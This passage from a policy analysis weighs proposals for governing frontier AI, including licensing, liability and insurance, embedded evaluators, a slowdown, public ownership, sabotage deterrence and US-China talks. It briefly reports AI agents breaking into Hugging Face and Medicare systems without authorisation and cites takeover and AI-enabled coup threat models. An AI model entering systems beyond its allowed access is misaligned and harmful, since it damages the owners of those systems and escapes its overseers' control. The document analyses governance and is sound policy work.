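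The industry has often failed to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. In December 2025, Trump tried to achieve by executive order what Congress had refused. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. Opponents argue that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled, so lawsuits may affect state laws even without a ruling.

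Lobbying has also affected controls on AI chips, which limit who can train a frontier model. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the administration had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties now want to tighten the rules.

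### Whether governments lack power or choose not to use it

Governments face four difficulties in particular.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect more than a year later. AISI's estimates suggest that frontier models' cyber abilities could grow several-fold in that time.

Expertise is another, since companies can outbid governments for the people who understand frontier models.

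Jurisdiction limits what most countries can do alone. Australia can punish an American company's Australian business, but it cannot inspect a training run in the United States. The EU has more leverage because few companies want to give up its market, but this gives it little power over someone who has already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model.

The fourth difficulty is that governments depend on the firms, which supply the models that institutes test, the records that investigators read and, in Britain, part of a public laboratory's resources.

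A sceptic can answer that states remain far stronger than the companies and have chosen not to act. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline supports this. The Commerce Department required an export licence for foreign users, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), and needed no new law, court hearing or published explanation to do so. The same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to, CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

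OpenAI complied but objected that such vetting "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing his customers. Britain and Australia could also give their institutes a legal right to test models, but neither has done so.

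A determined government can stop a release when the developer and its servers are within reach, but that power is of limited use if officials do not know when to use it. The June order followed a report from Amazon, and Anthropic's later tests suggested that the flaw was minor. Officials might have wanted to act on the Medicare break-in, but they did not learn of it for nearly three months.

Yet the lack of information is also partly a choice. The Commission already has the legal power to demand a company's documents and test its models, and Congress could give American officials the same power. They would still need staff who could interpret what they received. In Australia, the warning was written in plain English, but nobody opened it for a day and a half.

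## Proposals for stronger public control

Most proposals for stronger public control would get information to officials sooner or give them more power to act on it. Others would make harmful releases cost companies more, bring the technology under public ownership, or prepare society for dangerous capabilities that nobody can contain.

### Licensing before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a model above some threshold. Companies now largely set their own thresholds and judge their own safeguards. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Amodei mainly backed transparency laws until June 2026, when he called for binding controls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test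 models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

The FAA's record also shows how such a system can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more, because they can outbid it for specialists and there is no agreed standard for a safe test result.

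OpenAI never meant to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a licence to release would not have covered it. Licensing training would have, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. Amodei's proposal has since moved towards earlier control. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks when they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and again before releasing it. Authorities could stop any of these activities, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents.

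Licensing would delay useful models and add paperwork. Startups dispute that exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue spares them the burden, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. Other critics think the rules would be too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would leave regulators less room to be lenient, but they would still have to decide which systems it covered.

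A national licence could stop a domestic developer from publishing a model's weights, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or bind developers abroad.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under negligence law, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would make the company pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed extending it to advanced AI and requiring developers to carry insurance. Amodei prefers to keep liability based on fault, but he says complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits.

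Strict liability alone would not deter the firm in the earlier invented example, which weighed a $2 billion profit against a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm but could lose only its own worth of $100 billion. Insurance would make it pay for some of the remaining risk in advance. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, then:

*firm's expected loss = chance of disaster × (firm's worth + insurance cover)*

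| Compulsory cover | Premium | Firm's expected loss | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $16 billion | $0.16 billion | $1.16 billion | $0.84 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| $900 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The US Price-Anderson Act makes about $16 billion available for a nuclear accident by combining private insurance with payments from all reactor operators. Coverage six times as large would only remove the firm's gain from the release. Insurers might not offer that much, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to help them estimate the risk. They could still improve safety by charging careful developers less.

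To address the cap, Weil proposes extra damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the same release had a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor incident that revealed the same weakness. Punitive damages of $45 billion for that incident would add $9 billion to the firm's expected loss, bringing it to the full $10 billion without exceeding what the firm could pay. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation awarded, so an appeal court would probably reduce such an award.

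Liability works better for break-ins by a company's own AI agents than for biological attacks, whose victims may never learn which model helped the attackers. It would also do little about harm from a free model released by a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country.

### Evaluators inside the firm

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes a three-step plan for the industry. The first step is to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

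By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It can therefore examine how Anthropic trains and guards its models, but not the customer conversations behind cases such as the five biology projects.

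SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it has less freedom because it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have rotating teams of examiners. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR evaluator. Thezvi adds that AI companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

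There could be more evaluators with better access, but they would still lack the independence of bank examiners, who answer to the state and are not chosen by the banks. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to accept evaluators. Such a law could let a regulator appoint the evaluators and bill the company.

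### A coordinated slowdown

In the other two steps of Amodei's plan, AI companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and there would be coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the same year. An agreement could let every company slow down without falling behind a less careful rival.

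Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

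Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Mynavi News reports that it delayed its next model's main training run from November to January, by at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued. It is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make its successor more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants legislation to set it at about 60 to 90 days for large advances, with an option to extend it.

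Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days, and work on each one has to wait for the last. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models.

The delayed training run is evidence against thezvi's earlier conclusion that Anthropic would slow down only if others did. Yet companies are still releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

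An industry-wide agreement faces legal and political obstacles. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they improve their products, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown. Even if all American companies slowed down, open-weight developers elsewhere might not. If frontier models fell three months behind their expected progress while open models stayed on schedule, the frontier models' lead in cyber abilities would shrink from 4 to 7 months to between 1 and 4 months. The lead would shrink less if open-weight developers depend on distilling American models, because they would then slow down too.

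### A public or jointly run project

A government could instead own the most advanced models. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Other proposals would have several countries share a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Officials would decide when to train a model and who could use it, without pressure from shareholders. National security agencies could also help protect the model's weights. Nevo and colleagues thought the highest level of security would probably require their help.

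The cost would be enormous. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and SpaceXAI alone could exceed $230 billion over several years. Countries could share the cost through a joint project, but they would have to trust one another. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership, and the Soviet Union refused. A project among allies is more plausible, though China might respond by speeding up its own.

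Public ownership also concentrates power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who control advanced AI could seize power with little human help. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems could replace many of them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a private supplier can refuse some uses of its models, a check that would not exist if the government owned them.

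A legislature, courts and allied governments could share control of a public AGI project, with outside auditors checking how officials used it. This would help only if the people running the project could not shut the auditors out. The project would still have to decide which businesses and scientists could use its models, so it would face the same dual-use problem as companies.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

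In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can restrain one another without an agreement. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

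Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps on uncertain intelligence. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. He also notes that covert sabotage is hard to attribute. A government whose training run failed might blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

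The threat also has to be very credible if the prize is large. If sabotage costs the state only what it has spent, the project is worth continuing unless:

*chance of successful sabotage > 1 − (cost of the project ÷ value of the prize)*

A state that valued AI dominance at 50 times the cost of the project would continue unless it thought sabotage had more than a 98 per cent chance of succeeding. Repeated attacks could raise the chance that high, but they would also raise the risk of war.

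MAIM does little about terrorists, who can use an existing model without running a large project of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a separate policy for non-state actors. Governments would track advanced chips, partly through built-in location checks, and require stronger protection of model weights. AI companies would block dangerous requests. Chip controls can limit who trains new models, but they are weak against someone who rents computing power to run a model that is already public.

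### The "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also doubt that traditional arms control would work for AI, because inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell civilian systems from military ones. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose members would agree on markers to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant systems, help with the cost of compliance and shut non-members out of valuable markets.

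This would make military AI easier to monitor but would do little about misuse, since a criminal or terrorist is most likely to use a civilian model. The cartel could do more about misuse if it also made safety tests a condition of market access. The volume's editors suggest it could enforce the baseline standards that another contributor, Miles Brundage, wants.

The companies that wrote the standards could also use them to keep out competitors. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has already accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of AI governance. A cartel that excluded China would lack the developers of the leading open-weight models. If China joined, military rivals would have to show each other how to recognise their systems.

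### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange would take place by or in November, according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In November he told an American audience that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, in remarks quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

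Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

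An incident channel between the United States and China would require few resources, and both countries have an interest in it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised entry into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. If the agent that broke into the Medicare website had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, the US government might have had nothing to report for up to 83 days, because OpenAI had not told anyone.

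A hotline alone would not prevent misuse. China could also require its developers to test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before publishing them. It has little incentive to act alone if its companies gain users by publishing freely, and the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The two governments also disagree about wider rules. China wants the United Nations to play a central role, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

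### Accepting spread and building resilience

Some analysts think governments should assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and should focus on limiting the damage. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that trying to stop the spread is the wrong approach to misuse, because reaching a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper. She proposed using the time before a capability becomes widely available to prepare for it.

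In cybersecurity, this means finding and fixing flaws faster and replacing equipment that nobody can update. Governments can require some of this work. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to make manufacturers provide security updates for digital products, usually for at least five years. Small utilities would also need money and staff to install the updates.

In 2022, Kevin Esvelt recommended that governments search for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from travellers and wastewater, and stockpile protective equipment for essential workers. If infections doubled every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier would mean one-sixteenth as many infections when the response began. But even a very fast vaccine would arrive late. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to be able to have one ready within 100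 days. In that time, 100 infections growing at the same rate would become about 100 million if nothing slowed them and there were enough people to infect. If masks and other measures halved the growth rate, the number would be about 100,000.

Countries can prepare protective equipment without knowing which pathogen an attacker will use. Better detection and vaccines would also help against natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. But these measures do little for the first victims, an attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once, and countries would have to maintain their stockpiles for years without seeing any benefit.

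### The proposals compared

The table assumes that governments implement each proposal competently.

| Proposal | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Open-weight models | Firms' own failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Yes, for models within its reach | Yes, for models within its reach | New domestic releases only | Yes, if it covers training and internal use |
| Strict liability and insurance | Partly, if victims can identify the model | Weakly, because harm may exceed any cover | Weakly, especially abroad | Yes, when victims know who is responsible |
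| Embedded evaluators | Indirectly, by checking safeguards | Indirectly, by checking safeguards | No, once the weights are public | Yes |
| Coordinated slowdown | Gains time for repairs | Gains some time | Only if their developers join | Gains time to fix them |
| Public project | Yes, through control of access | Yes, through control of access | Only if the state also bans publication | Replaces them with the state's own |
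| Threat of sabotage | No | No | No | Only by deterring reckless projects |
| AI cartel | Only with added safety standards | Only with added safety standards | Only if Chinese developers join | Partly, through safety standards |
| US-China dialogue | Could speed up warnings | Possible subject for talks | Only if China agrees to limits | Warns the other country, if firms report |
| Resilience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits the damage |

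Resilience is the only proposal that would work against an open-weight model no matter who published it. It is slow, since utilities have to replace old equipment and governments have to build stockpiles. Licensing or a slowdown could delay the most dangerous models until that work was further along, though neither could contain them permanently.
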